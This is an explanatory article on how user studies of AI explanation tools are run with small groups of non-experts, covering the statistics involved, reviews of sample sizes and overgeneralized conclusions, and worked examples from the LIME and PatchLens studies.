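# User studies of AI explanations with small groups of non-experts: how they are run and what they can show

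## What is a user study of an AI explanation, and which statistical ideas does it rest on?

With many AI models, a person cannot tell from the model itself why it gave a particular output. An explanation system is any method or tool meant to help people understand such a model or its outputs. In a user study, people work with an explanation system while researchers record how well they perform, how much they understand or what they think of it. Most evaluations in explainable AI (XAI), the field that develops these systems, involve no people. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 97 user studies, reports that about 20% do. The participants are often non-experts, meaning people without training in AI, though they may be experts in another field. Researchers often test a few dozen of them and then write about "users" in general. Whether that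 generalization is sound depends on the design of the study and on a few statistical ideas.

### Why researchers test explanations on people

Suppose a classifier labels film reviews as positive or negative, and an explanation system colours the words behind each label, darker for words that counted more. Researchers can check the colouring without human participants by deleting the dark words and seeing whether the classifier becomes less sure of its label. If it does, the highlights describe the model faithfully, by that standard at least. This check doesn't show what readers understand from the colours.

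Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*. They recruited 50 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do paid online tasks, and showed each of them 150 sentences from online reviews with coloured words. Participants rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. In fact there was no model, and the researchers had set the colour intensities at random, so colour was the only information about importance on the screen. Even so, the 7,500 ratings also varied with features such as word length, and short words received lower ratings. Replacing the colours with bar charts removed the influence of word length. People would have misread the highlights in the same way even if the highlighting method had been perfectly faithful to a model, and no calculation on the model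 would have revealed the problem.

The most common kind of explanation is feature highlights, which mark the parts of an input, such as words, that most influenced the output. Example-based explanations show cases that the model treats as similar to the one at hand. A counterfactual explanation names a change to the input that would have changed the output, for example that the bank's model would have approved the loan if the applicant's income had been higher. Displays of a model's internals show the computation between input and output. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) presents a browser tool of this kind, which shows the words closest to a language model's intermediate state at every layer. A user can drag one such state from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower into a prompt about the Colosseum and see the predicted city change from Rome to Paris.

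### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, divided the evaluation of explanations into three levels, and reviews of the field still use their terms. In application-grounded evaluation, real users do the real task. For example, doctors diagnose patients with the system's help, and researchers might record whether they catch more errors. This gives the strongest evidence and costs the most. Human-grounded evaluation also uses people, but simplifies the task so that lay participants can do it. They might pick the better of two explanations, or predict a model's output from an input and an explanation. Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no participants and scores an explanation by a formal proxy for quality, such as how few features it contains. Doshi-Velez and Kim think this is most appropriate once experiments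 with people have validated the proxy, though they also allow it for immature methods and where human experiments would be unethical.

User studies with non-experts are mostly human-grounded, but papers differ on where application-grounded evaluation begins. *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems* (Mangold, Zietz and colleagues, 2025), a review of 65 user studies, describes application-grounded evaluation as work with domain experts. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) includes any test in which a system's intended users, expert or not, do the intended task. The wider definition seems preferable, since the public is the intended user of many explanation systems. Under either definition, Doshi-Velez and Kim's main recommendation applies, which is that a paper's claim should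 match its type of evaluation. A proxy task, meaning a simplified task that replaces the work the system is meant to support, can show which explanations people understand under controlled conditions. A claim about diagnosis in a hospital needs a test in a hospital, or at least one on a closely related task.

Some researchers now use language models in place of human participants, because human studies are slow and expensive. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports prediction tests with both human users and language-model judges. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates a weakness in replacing people entirely. In its tests, language models predicted the outputs of text classifiers on items that the classifier got wrong half the time, so a language model that always gave the correct label would have scored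 0.5. The language models scored above 0.7 on several datasets when given a description of the task and the class names, but no explanation or example of the classifier's behaviour. Adding explanations changed their predictions only a little. When the researchers hid the class names behind labels such as "Class_1", the best-scoring explanation did nothing more than reveal the hidden names. Poché and colleagues do not claim that the language models ignored the explanations altogether, but a good score on such a test is weak evidence that a person would learn anything from the explanation.

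### What researchers measure, and why the measures disagree

One common measure is how well participants predict the model's output on new inputs, called forward simulation. If the film-review classifier is usually right, a participant who judges reviews well will also predict its output well, even without understanding the model. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, therefore gave equal weight to inputs that the model had classified correctly and incorrectly, and kept the explained examples separate from the test items. Other studies measure how accurate people's decisions are when they have the AI's help, or test participants' knowledge of how the model works. Many studies collect ratings of trust, satisfaction or mental effort, either alongside these measures or instead of them, usually on a five- or seven-point scale.

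These measures can give opposite results. Buçinca and colleagues built a simulated AI that judged from photographs whether the fat content of a meal exceeded a given percentage. Its explanations showed either four similar plates or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. In an experiment where 183 people had to predict the AI's answer, 62% preferred the similar plates. In a separate experiment, people made the decision themselves with the AI's advice, and 63% of the 65 participants who saw explanations preferred the ingredient lists. Yet when the AI's advice was wrong, these participants answered correctly only 48% of the time with ingredient lists, compared with 63% with similar plates.

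Buçinca and colleagues suspect that mental effort explains the reversal. Someone who has to predict the AI's answer must study its explanations, while someone who has to judge a meal can skip them and follow the AI's advice. A participant who accepts every recommendation from an AI that is right 75% of the time will have a decision accuracy of 75%, even without reading any explanations. Ratings may reflect how easy or plausible an explanation felt, which may not match what people learned from it. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that participants' ratings of explanations predicted whether they would answer correctly, although the data do not exclude a modest link. In Lincroft and colleagues' PatchLens study, 61 non-experts used either PatchLens or an established tool, Transformer Explainer. The comparison on the knowledge test was inconclusive, but the PatchLens group reported lower mental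 demand. The ratings alone would have made PatchLens look better than the full results support.

### The statistical terms, on one invented study

Suppose researchers want to know whether coloured words help people predict the film-review classifier's labels. Their target population, the people they want to draw a conclusion about, is adults without AI training who read reviews online. Their sample, the people they test, is 30 such adults who answered an advertisement. A computer randomly assigns 15 of them to study reviews with coloured words and the other 15 to study the same reviews in plain text. Each participant then predicts the classifier's label for 20 new reviews, all without colours. The colour group averages 68% correct and the plain-text group 62%. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around their group's mean, is 12 percentage points in each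 group.

*Interpreting Randomized Controlled Trials* distinguishes random sampling from random allocation, which is also called random assignment. Random sampling means drawing the participants by lot from the target population. Random assignment means deciding by lot which condition each participant sees. The invented study uses only random assignment. This makes the two groups alike on average in age, patience, reading skill and everything else, so the researchers can attribute a difference larger than chance would plausibly produce to the colours. It does not make the 30 volunteers resemble the adults who never saw the advertisement. Random sampling would do that, because it matches sample and population on both measured and unmeasured characteristics, within the limits of sampling error, according to a passage by Shadish and colleagues in *How to Assess the External Validity and Model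 Validity of Therapeutic Trials*. Health-care studies have the same gap, since they usually recruit whoever is easiest to reach and randomise afterwards, as *Randomized Allocation to Treatment Groups and the Importance of Adjusting for Covariates* notes.

With 30 other participants the averages would have come out somewhat differently. The standard error measures by how much: it is the standard deviation that a mean would show over many repetitions of the study. Fortunately one study is enough to estimate it, by dividing the standard deviation of individual scores by the square root of the number of people:

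SE of one group's mean = 12 / √15 ≈ 3.1 points

SE of the difference = √(3.1² + 3.1²) ≈ 4.4 points

*On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean* checks the formula for the standard error of a single mean on blood-sugar readings from 36 people. The formula gives 5 mg/dl, and 10,000 simulated repetitions gave 5.01. Because the formula divides by the square root of the number of participants, researchers need four times as many participants to halve the standard error.

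A 95% confidence interval for the difference extends about two standard errors (2.05 for groups of this size) on either side of the observed 6 points, which gives 6 ± 9, or −3 to +15 points. If the researchers repeated the study many times and computed an interval each time, 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference. The 95% is the success rate of this procedure, not the probability that the true difference lies between −3 and +15 points.

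A significance test uses the same quantities to calculate a p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one, in either direction, if the colours made no difference. In the invented study it is about 0.18. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. This result is not significant, which agrees with an interval that includes zero. But the interval also includes a gain of 15 points, so it would be wrong to report that colours do not help. The probability that a study of 30 people would detect a real benefit is its statistical power. Such misreadings are common even among people with advanced training in statistics, according to *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of 55 studies. One widespread error is the belief that a significant effect must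 be large.

Researchers measure the size of a difference separately, with the effect size d. This is the difference between the two means divided by the standard deviation of individual scores, here 6 / 12 = 0.5. It has no unit, so researchers can use it to compare studies that used different tests and scales. *Common statistical errors in systematic reviews* lists mistaking the standard error for the standard deviation among the most common data-entry errors in such reviews. In the invented study, this mistake would raise d from 0.5 to 1.9.

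### Three questions to keep apart

In the invented study, one group scored 68% and the other 62%. That difference describes these 30 participants, but by itself it does not show whether the colours caused it or random assignment happened to put better guessers in one group.

A confidence interval shows how precisely a study measured an effect, and in small studies it is often wide. Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, and so were not quite lay people. One of their explanation methods was LIME, which estimates how much each feature contributed to an output. With film reviews, LIME raised the accuracy of participants' predictions by 1.0 percentage point, with a confidence interval from −8.6 to 10.6. With tables of personal data, from which a model predicted people's income, the gain was 11.3 points, with an interval from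 2.4 to 20.1, and was statistically significant. A true gain of 6 points in both cases would fit the data, so these results don't establish that LIME helps with tables and not with text.

None of the calculations above shows whether the result holds for other people, tasks or models. *Confidence intervals* points out that the reasoning behind an interval assumes an ideally random sample and no source of error except chance. The range from −3 to +15 therefore does not account for self-selection (people who answer advertisements may differ from those who do not), a different set of reviews or a different classifier. With 30,000 volunteers instead of 30, the same calculation would shrink the interval to about a quarter of a point on either side of the estimate, but it would still not account for any of the three. Even a perfect random sample of the target population would remove only the self-selection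 problem, because the researchers would still have chosen the reviews and the classifier themselves.

Whether a study in one setting is enough depends on the claim. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) reports that the importance shown for other words can change how lay people understand the importance of a given word. The paper limits this finding to its own setting of English text, English-speaking crowdworkers and colour-coded words, and calls it a "proof of existence". One setting is enough to establish that people can misread a common kind of display. The claim that explanations help users covers many kinds of people and tasks, so establishing it takes evidence from more than one setting.

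## How many people take part, who are they, and what do authors conclude from them?

By one count, 128 of 18,254 XAI papers (0.7%) report a test of their explanations on people. The figure comes from *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, by Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), who spent three months with a professional librarian refining a search of Scopus, a large database of scientific publications. The search returned papers and preprints with terms such as "explainable AI" or "interpretable machine learning" in the title or abstract. A narrower search kept the 253 that also contained a phrase such as "user evaluation", "human experiment" or "end-user feedback". Three people with a background in XAI then scored these by hand. They found some kind of test with people in 128, found none in 109, and set 16 aside as off topic.

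The 109 papers without a test had used words in their titles or abstracts that suggest one. Some authors considered their method explainable by design and saw no need to try it on anyone. Others compared its output with labels from human annotators, or trained the model on data from people. Suh and colleagues accepted neither as evidence that a person understands the explanation.

### How rare are tests with people?

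The 0.7% figure is uncertain because the team read only the 253 papers. They counted the remaining 18,001 as having no human test because their titles and abstracts lacked the right phrase. That phrase had to combine a word like "user" or "human" with "experiment", "test", "trial", "evaluation", "validation", "feedback" or "interview". "Study" was not on the list, so a paper whose abstract mentioned a "user study" but used none of the listed phrases would have been counted as having no human test.

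There is some evidence that Suh and colleagues' search missed many papers with user studies. Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*, analysed 607 XAI papers with user studies, nearly five times as many as Suh and colleagues found. The two teams may have searched different pools of papers, but 607 would be 3.3% of the 18,254 papers in Suh and colleagues' pool. Suh and colleagues expected errors in their search and pointed out that even a tenfold undercount would leave the share at 7%.

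The share of XAI papers that report user studies also depends on which papers are counted. Suh and colleagues count any paper with "XAI" in its abstract, including work in the sciences that uses explanations to discover how some system functions. Experts can often check such a discovery directly, without a user study, but Suh and colleagues expect these cases to be a small minority. Nauta and colleagues, whom they cite, examined a narrower set of 300 papers from leading AI conferences and found a much higher share, with one in five testing a method on actual users. The true share is probably between a few percent and a fifth. Even if it is a fifth, most explanation systems are published without evidence that anyone understands them.

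*Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026) reports that 77% of 617 XAI papers at three machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024 proposed a new method. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) reviews 52 publications on saliency maps (a form of feature highlights), which contain 68 user studies. In 52% of the publications the user study evaluated a technical innovation, and in the other 48% it was the main contribution. One reason samples are small may be that user studies are often an addition to technical work, although neither paper tested this.

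### How many people take part?

*Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed figures. It surveys 100 peer-reviewed articles on systems such as search engines and recommenders. The articles reported 121 user studies with between 3 and 680 participants each (mean 95.37, standard deviation 126.10). Two thirds of the studies (81 of 121) had fewer than 100 participants.

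The mean of 95 participants is a poor guide to the size of a typical study here, because the standard deviation is 126. No study can have fewer than zero participants, so none can be more than 95 below the mean, and some must be far above it for the standard deviation to be that large. Deviations above and below a mean cancel out, so several small studies must offset each very large one.

Ten invented studies with 12, 16, 20, 25, 30, 45, 75, 120, 190 and 420 participants have the same pattern. Their mean of 95 and standard deviation of 127 almost exactly match the survey's, and seven of the ten have fewer than 100 participants. Yet half have 30 or fewer, and the mean would fall to 59 without the study of 420. The median, the value with half the studies on either side, is about 38 and is more informative for a set like this.

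The survey's figures also combine different kinds of research. Of the 121 studies, 65 were quantitative, 20 were qualitative and 36 mixed the two approaches. Nearly all the qualitative studies used interviews, for which a sample of ten can be reasonable. In an experiment, though, even the total number of participants can be misleading, because comparisons between groups depend on the size of each group. If 95 people take part and each sees only one of three conditions, each group has about 32 people.

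Of the 128 papers in which Suh and colleagues found a human test, 13 did not report how many people took part and 3 gave only an approximate number. Some of the others had only two or three participants, all domain experts. In many papers, a large sample would not have made up for the weakness of the test, because people were asked little more than whether they found the output explainable, or which of two explanations was better when one was plainly defective, for instance with grammatical errors.

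### Do authors explain their sample sizes?

Authors rarely explain how they chose the number of participants. Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, reviewed 220 papers published between January 2012 and July 2022 that asked people about AI explanations. They excluded studies with five or fewer participants. They found no justification of the sample size in 194 of the papers (88.2%).

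Peters and Carman accepted four kinds of justification for a sample size, most of which are easy to meet. The strictest is a power analysis, a calculation made before the study of how many participants it needs to detect an effect of a given size with a given probability. They also accepted a rule of thumb or a comparison with earlier studies, a practical constraint such as funding, and, for interviews, saturation, the point at which further participants add no new ideas. Stating that the budget allowed for 40 people would presumably have been enough. None of the 27 purely qualitative papers justified its sample size, and 111 of the 126 purely quantitative papers (88.1%) reported no power analysis. Peters and Carman accept that a power analysis may be too much to expect of a pilot or exploratory study, but only 11 of the 220 papers described their research that way.

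The 26 papers that justified their sample size tended to have larger samples (p = .009), although the correlation was weak (0.18). This doesn't show that writing a justification makes researchers recruit more people, since teams with the money for a large study may also be the ones who know how to plan it.

Comparison with earlier studies is the weakest of the accepted reasons for a sample size. Peters and Carman refer researchers to several guides on sample size, including Caine's 2016 paper on "local standards" at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction. Reviewers can use a local standard, meaning what is usual in a research community, to recognise an odd sample size, but not to establish that the usual size is sufficient. If most studies in a field are too small to detect the effects they test for, a new study that follows the standard will be too small as well.

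### Who takes part?

Half of the 121 studies in the survey by Zhang and colleagues did not report participants' ages. Forty-two gave an age range, and on average the youngest participant was 20 and the oldest 50. Twenty-eight gave a mean age, and these means ranged from 20.7 to 61.0 years, with an average of 34.7. Older adults therefore seem scarce, even though many of them use the systems being studied. Only 56 studies reported gender. On average, 47.6% of their participants were women, and women were the majority in 26, so these studies show no sign of a general gender imbalance. Other reviewers have found that most XAI user studies draw on Western populations, which narrows the samples further.

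For research on non-experts, the most important gap in reporting is participants' knowledge of AI, because that defines the group. Only 34 of the 121 studies reported it, and the other 87 (72%) gave no information. Peters and Carman found a similar gap in papers about lay people. Of their 220 papers, 152 (69.1%) had only lay users as their intended audience. In 107 of those (70.4%), nothing indicated that the researchers had asked participants about a background in programming, computer science or AI. Most such participants came from crowdsourcing platforms such as Mechanical Turk, and some may well be professional software developers.

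A few programmers in the sample can affect the results, because people differ in how they respond to explanations. Peters and Carman cite several studies that found such differences. People with technical training may already know what a heat map or an importance score is, while others see one for the first time in the study. Suppose that 30% of participants can program, and that an explanation raises their scores by 15 points but does nothing for the rest. The average gain is then 4.5 points (0.3 × 15). Random assignment makes this a fair estimate for this mix of participants. But a paper that calls them all lay users would report that the explanation helped lay users, when it helped only the programmers.

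The 70.4% partly reflects how Peters and Carman coded the papers. They classed participants as lay users when a paper described them only as crowdworkers or students, so a paper that gave no details about its participants was likely to count as a lay-user study without a background check. The 72% in the survey by Zhang and colleagues does not depend on this rule and covers participants of all kinds. The two reviews may share some papers, so they are not fully independent, but in both, roughly seven in ten studies do not make participants' backgrounds clear.

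Suh and colleagues also often could not tell where participants worked, what education they had or how they were connected to the authors. Participants who work with the authors may have reasons to praise a new method. Many of the studies used college students, a doubtful choice when the eventual users are doctors, pilots or security specialists. Pičulin and colleagues examined 607 papers and likewise found that in most user studies, the participants and conditions bore little resemblance to real users and conditions of use.

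### What do authors conclude?

A study of 40 crowdworkers can support conclusions about those 40 people, but conclusions about larger groups need further argument. Peters and Carman checked how broadly authors generalized. They classed a paper's conclusions as restricted if they were limited to the participants, to a particular population such as American users, or to "many" people, and as unrestricted if they were about people, users or humans in general. Of the 220 papers, 150 (68.2%) contained unrestricted conclusions. The share was higher among purely quantitative papers (99 of 126, or 79%) than among qualitative and mixed ones (51 of 94, or 54%).

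One example of an unrestricted conclusion is "People prefer item-centric but not user-centric or socio-centric explanations." The restricted version begins "Participants preferred", which limits the claim to the people studied instead of extending it to everyone who might receive such an explanation. A developer who reads the unrestricted version may build a recommender for millions of customers on the preferences of a sample whose composition nobody recorded. Of the 107 papers on lay users that did not check technical background, 84 (78.5%) had unrestricted conclusions.

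Peters and Carman conclude that overgeneralization is pervasive in the field. It is probably common, but parts of their argument are weaker than they appear from the numbers.

One difficulty with the coding is that a single broad sentence in the abstract, results, discussion or conclusion was enough to class a paper as unrestricted, however careful the rest of it was. Verb tense could decide the classification, since "users prefer" counted as broad and "users preferred" as restricted. Another sentence coded as broad opens with "Our pilot study revealed" and goes on to say what users are more interested in. Many readers would take this as a report about the pilot study, but the rule treats it as a claim about users in general.

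Peters and Carman defend the rule by arguing that authors revise a paper many times before it appears, so they presumably consider any broad sentence that survives to be warranted. This is plausible for a headline claim in an abstract, but less so for the tense of a verb, because scientific writers often state findings in the present tense by habit. Different people can apply the rule and get similar results. Peters and Carman's agreement with each other was good for every classification, with a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.71 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Two outside raters, who judged the scope of conclusions in a quarter of the papers, reached 0.66 and 0.74 against Peters and Carman's judgments. But this agreement doesn't show that the rule picks out claims that authors would actually defend, and the share of papers with such claims is probably below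 68.2%.

Some authors surely qualify their claims in a section on limitations, but Pičulin and colleagues found that most user studies in the 607 papers they reviewed did not discuss limitations.

A second difficulty is that justifying a sample's size doesn't show that the sample is representative. Of the 150 papers with unrestricted conclusions, 127 had no such justification, and Peters and Carman infer that their authors lacked the basis for generalizing. Both the missing justifications and the broad conclusions are faults, but the first is only weak evidence for the second. A power analysis, like a confidence interval, concerns only precision, and it would give the same answer for a random sample of the population as for sixty students from one course. A paper can therefore overgeneralize despite a flawless power analysis, while one without a power analysis may have tested a thousand people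 from a dozen countries. Peters and Carman also note that a large sample can be unrepresentative because it is homogeneous.

### Do broader claims come with larger samples?

Peters and Carman reason that if authors fitted their conclusions to their evidence, papers with broad conclusions should have larger samples than papers with restricted ones. Among the 126 quantitative papers, they found no statistically significant difference in sample size (p = .061). They take this as a sign that many of the broad conclusions lacked sufficient support.

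The result is inconclusive but leans towards a link between larger samples and broader conclusions. The correlation was 0.17, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.34, which is compatible with no link and with a moderate one. If every paper with broad conclusions is paired with every paper with restricted ones, the paper with broad conclusions has the larger sample in about 62% of pairs, counting ties as half. With no link, the figure would be 50%. Only 27 of the 126 papers had restricted conclusions, so the comparison has little power. The review faults other papers for untested sample sizes, but part of its own case rests on this comparison, which may also have been too small.

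Fourteen of the 220 papers were preprints that had not yet passed peer review. When Peters and Carman repeated the analysis without them, papers with broad conclusions did have significantly larger samples (p = .027). The 62% rose only to 65%, but this was enough to bring the p-value below the conventional threshold of 0.05. The change in significance does not show that the link exists only among peer-reviewed papers. Both analyses suggest a modest tendency for broader claims to accompany larger samples, though neither measures it precisely.

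Peters and Carman say they included preprints because they wanted to know how researchers in general extrapolate, and peer review might hide this by forcing authors to tone down their claims. That is a fair reason, and their other main findings showed the same trend without the preprints. But a non-significant result is still not evidence that no link exists.

Testing whether sample size correlates with the breadth of a paper's conclusions would have limited value even with thousands of papers. A strong correlation would not show that the broad claims were justified, because 600 crowdworkers may be as unrepresentative of people in general as 60. The absence of a correlation would not show that the claims were unjustified, because all the samples might have been large enough for their purpose. The stronger evidence in the review is that most papers on lay users contain no sign that anyone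 checked whether the participants were lay people, and most of those papers draw conclusions about users or people in general. Peters and Carman recommend that journals require authors to state how far their results generalize and why.

### Conclusions about the explanation itself

Authors can also claim too much about the explanation, even when they are careful about which people their results apply to. According to Pičulin and colleagues, most user studies of XAI do not compare explanations with a baseline, which is a condition without the explanation under test, or with placebo explanations. In the invented study of film reviews, the baseline was the group that saw plain text. Without that group, an average of 68% correct would not show whether the coloured words had helped anyone.

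A placebo explanation looks like an explanation but contains no information about the model. The researchers in the invented study could add a third group that sees randomly coloured words. If that group also reached 68%, the benefit would have come from something other than the information in the colours, perhaps from people reading coloured text more slowly. Had the researchers compared only coloured and plain text, they would have credited the highlighting method with a gain that random colouring also produced. Pičulin and colleagues also found that most of the studies lack reproducibility, which makes it hard for another team to repeat them with the missing control group or with different participants.

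## What happens in such a study, from recruitment to result?

*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced LIME, the highlighting method that Hase and Bansal tested on undergraduates, and included three experiments with people. These are early examples of user studies of AI explanations, and some of their weaknesses still occur in studies published this year.

### The LIME experiments of 2016

Two of the experiments took place on Mechanical Turk. The researchers had trained two classifiers to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The first had learned accidental clues, such as words in message headers. It labelled 94.0% of unseen posts correctly, but only 57.3% of a new collection of web pages about religion. The researchers removed many of these clues from the data before training the second classifier, which did worse on the posts (88.6%) and better on the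 web pages (69.0%). The crowdworkers had a basic knowledge of religion and no expertise in machine learning. They looked at a few documents with the words behind each classifier's decision highlighted, then chose the classifier they expected to work better in the real world.

Each version of this experiment had 100 participants. They were good at picking the second classifier, and those who saw LIME's highlights did better than those who saw highlights from a simpler method. Because no group judged from the documents alone, the experiment can rank the highlighting methods but can't show how much highlights help.

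In the other Mechanical Turk experiment, 10 people marked words that the worse classifier should ignore, and the researchers retrained it once for each person. Five people then worked on each of the 10 new classifiers, and another five on each of the 50 that resulted, which produced 250 classifiers. The classifiers' average accuracy on the web pages rose, although participants spent only 3.6 minutes on a round and did not know that the web pages existed. Each of the 250 classifiers builds on the choices of one of the first 10 people, so they are not independent results.

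The third and better-known experiment used photographs. The researchers trained a classifier on 20 pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so that it would learn to recognise snow. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions. Eight were right, and the two errors were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same pictures with LIME's highlights and answered the questions again.

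| | Before the highlights | After the highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background as a clue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Because the task required some familiarity with misleading patterns in data, the study used students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning rather than lay participants. The experiment had no control group. Some students may have noticed the snow because they looked at the same ten pictures twice, or because being asked again made them doubt their first answer. These effects probably explain only part of the increase from 12 to 25.

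The fall in trust is less certain than it looks, because the totals do not show how many students changed their minds in each direction. If seven students lost their trust and nobody gained any, a significance test of the changes gives a p-value of 0.016. If all ten lost it and three others gained it, the totals are the same but the p-value is 0.09. The researchers had also made the classifier bad on purpose, so less trust was always the right response, and the study does not show whether the highlights would preserve trust in a good one. *Why Should I Trust You?* acknowledges the small sample but still presents the result as a demonstration that explanations are useful.

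### How 70 submissions became 61 participants

The PatchLens paper of 2026 describes its study in much more detail, including the people who are not in the results. Before the main study, Lincroft and colleagues tried the first complete version of their tool on 10 philosophy graduate students. Nine of them filled in the System Usability Scale, a ten-question form that gives a score from 0 to 100. Their mean score was 51.9, well below the usual benchmark of 68. Because so few people answered, the team treated the score as a sign of problems and not as a measurement. Participants had struggled to navigate the tool without outside guidance, so the team built a walkthrough into it.

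For the main study, the researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a site similar to Mechanical Turk. Screening questions excluded applicants with a formal background in AI, such as research, model development, a specialised degree or university teaching. Applicants also had to report at least moderate interest in how generative AI tools work, so the results describe interested non-experts rather than the general public.

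People who completed the study received $12, and the median session took 54 minutes. People who failed the screen received $0.14. This difference gives applicants a reason to adjust their answers, and four people submitted the first survey several times, changing their stated AI background until they passed. The team noticed the repeated submissions and removed all four, but it could not have detected someone in this way who concealed their background on the first attempt.

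The team approved 70 submissions. It excluded three from the analysis because the participants had not completed the final survey, and six more for the reasons in the table.

| | PatchLens | Transformer Explainer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved submissions | | | 70 |
| Completed the final survey | 36 | 31 | 67 |
| Removed for changing their stated background | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Removed because the system had assigned them to both tools | 1 | 0 | 1 |
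| Removed for finishing the final survey in under five minutes | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Analysed | 32 | 29 | 61 |

The researchers assigned participants to the tools at random, but two groups of about 30 people can still differ by chance. The Transformer Explainer group started out more interested in learning about AI, by 0.67 standard deviations. Chance typically produces gaps of about a quarter of a standard deviation between groups of this size, so 0.67 is unusual, though less surprising when researchers compare the groups on several characteristics. But the PatchLens group had seen more about AI in the media (by 0.40 standard deviations) and used generative AI somewhat more often (by 0.26).

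### What participants did and what the test asked

Each participant used only one tool, since anyone who used both would have carried knowledge from the first to the second. The PatchLens group followed a nine-unit tutorial with 18 example prompts. The tutorial taught them to read a language model's intermediate states as words and to move one of these states from one prompt into another. The other group used Transformer Explainer, which shows how text passes through the components of GPT-2, a small, older language model, as the model predicts the next word. Lincroft and colleagues chose Transformer Explainer because it is the most widely used interactive tool for learning how such models are built.

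The tools differ in many ways, so a difference in results could not be traced to a single cause. PatchLens runs larger models, uses fewer technical terms and has a different tutorial. Any of these could affect the results as much as the chance to alter the model's internal states.

After using their tool, participants answered 13 multiple-choice questions about how language models produce text. One question was about a model that writes that it is 99% sure the Eiffel Tower is in Berlin. The correct answer was that the "99%" is generated text like the rest of the sentence, not a measured probability. The researchers limited the test to material that both tools could teach. This was fair to Transformer Explainer, but the test therefore didn't cover what PatchLens was built to show, which is what a model's intermediate states contain and what happens when someone alters them.

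Participants did not take the test before using a tool. A first test would have lengthened the session and alerted them to what they should look for. Random assignment still allows a comparison between the groups, but without a first test the study cannot show how much anyone learned. It also cannot show that either tool taught anything, because there was no group without a tool. Both groups did much better than the 3 or so correct answers out of 13 expected from guessing, but 52 of the 61 participants used generative AI at least several times a week and may have known some of the answers already.

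### Why the knowledge test settled so little

The PatchLens group averaged 7.44 correct answers out of 13, and the Transformer Explainer group averaged 8.66. The difference is −1.22 questions, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.78 to 0.34.

Lincroft and colleagues do not claim that either tool taught more or that the two are equivalent. The interval includes zero, but it also includes an advantage of 2.78 questions for Transformer Explainer, which is more than a fifth of the test. To show equivalence, researchers have to decide in advance how large a difference is negligible, and the whole interval has to lie within that limit. If the limit were one question in either direction, this interval would extend far beyond it. The study was also too small to reliably detect a true difference smaller than 2.20 questions.

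The interval does, however, exclude a PatchLens advantage of more than about a third of a question. So PatchLens probably does not teach this material clearly better than the existing tool, at least for people like these participants and in a single session.

One question turned out to favour Transformer Explainer through its wording. It described a user who gives a chatbot three labelled film reviews before asking about a fourth, and asked what changes inside the model. The correct answer was that the model uses the examples as input while its weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay the same. Transformer Explainer uses the word "weights". The PatchLens tutorial teaches the same idea through examples and never mentions the word. A PatchLens participant could therefore have understood the idea and still not have recognised the right answer. (The paper states that all four answer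 options refer to weights. In the printed version of the test three do, including the correct one.)

Without this question the difference shrinks from −1.22 to −0.91, so this one question out of 13 accounts for a quarter of the gap. The share of correct answers to it was about 31 percentage points lower in the PatchLens group. The researchers noticed the problem only when they reviewed the test afterwards, and they kept the question in their main analysis. That was the right decision, because dropping questions after seeing the scores would let a team remove the ones that hurt its own tool. They reported the result without the question separately, along with three other checks.

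| Analysis | Difference in correct answers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 13 questions, 61 participants | −1.22 | −2.78 to 0.34 |
| Without the question about weights | −0.91 | −2.36 to 0.54 |
| Without the easiest question | −1.13 | −2.65 to 0.39 |
| Adjusted for two starting differences between the groups | −1.28 | −3.07 to 0.51 |
| With the six removed participants | −0.54 | −2.08 to 0.99 |

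All five estimates favour Transformer Explainer, but their intervals all include zero. Adjusting for starting differences hardly changes the estimate, so the imbalance in interest is probably not the main reason for the gap.

Removing the six participants affects the result most. With them included, the gap is less than half as large, because the four people removed from the PatchLens group scored high. The group means imply that these four averaged at least 8.5 correct answers, above their group's mean of 7.44, even if both people removed from the Transformer Explainer group scored zero. Three of the four had changed their stated AI background to pass the screen, and they may well have scored higher because they knew more about AI than the study allowed. If so, it was right to remove them from a study of non-experts. It is still uncomfortable that the main result depends so much on whether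 six people are included, and readers can judge the decision only because the paper reports both results.

### What the PatchLens study did find

Participants rated the mental demand of their session from 0 to 10. The median was 7 with PatchLens and 8 with Transformer Explainer. Across all possible pairs of one participant from each group, the Transformer Explainer participant gave the higher rating more often than the lower one, by 38 percentage points (95% interval 12 to 61). Ratings of usability, engagement and comprehensibility also favoured PatchLens, but the 95% intervals for those differences include zero.

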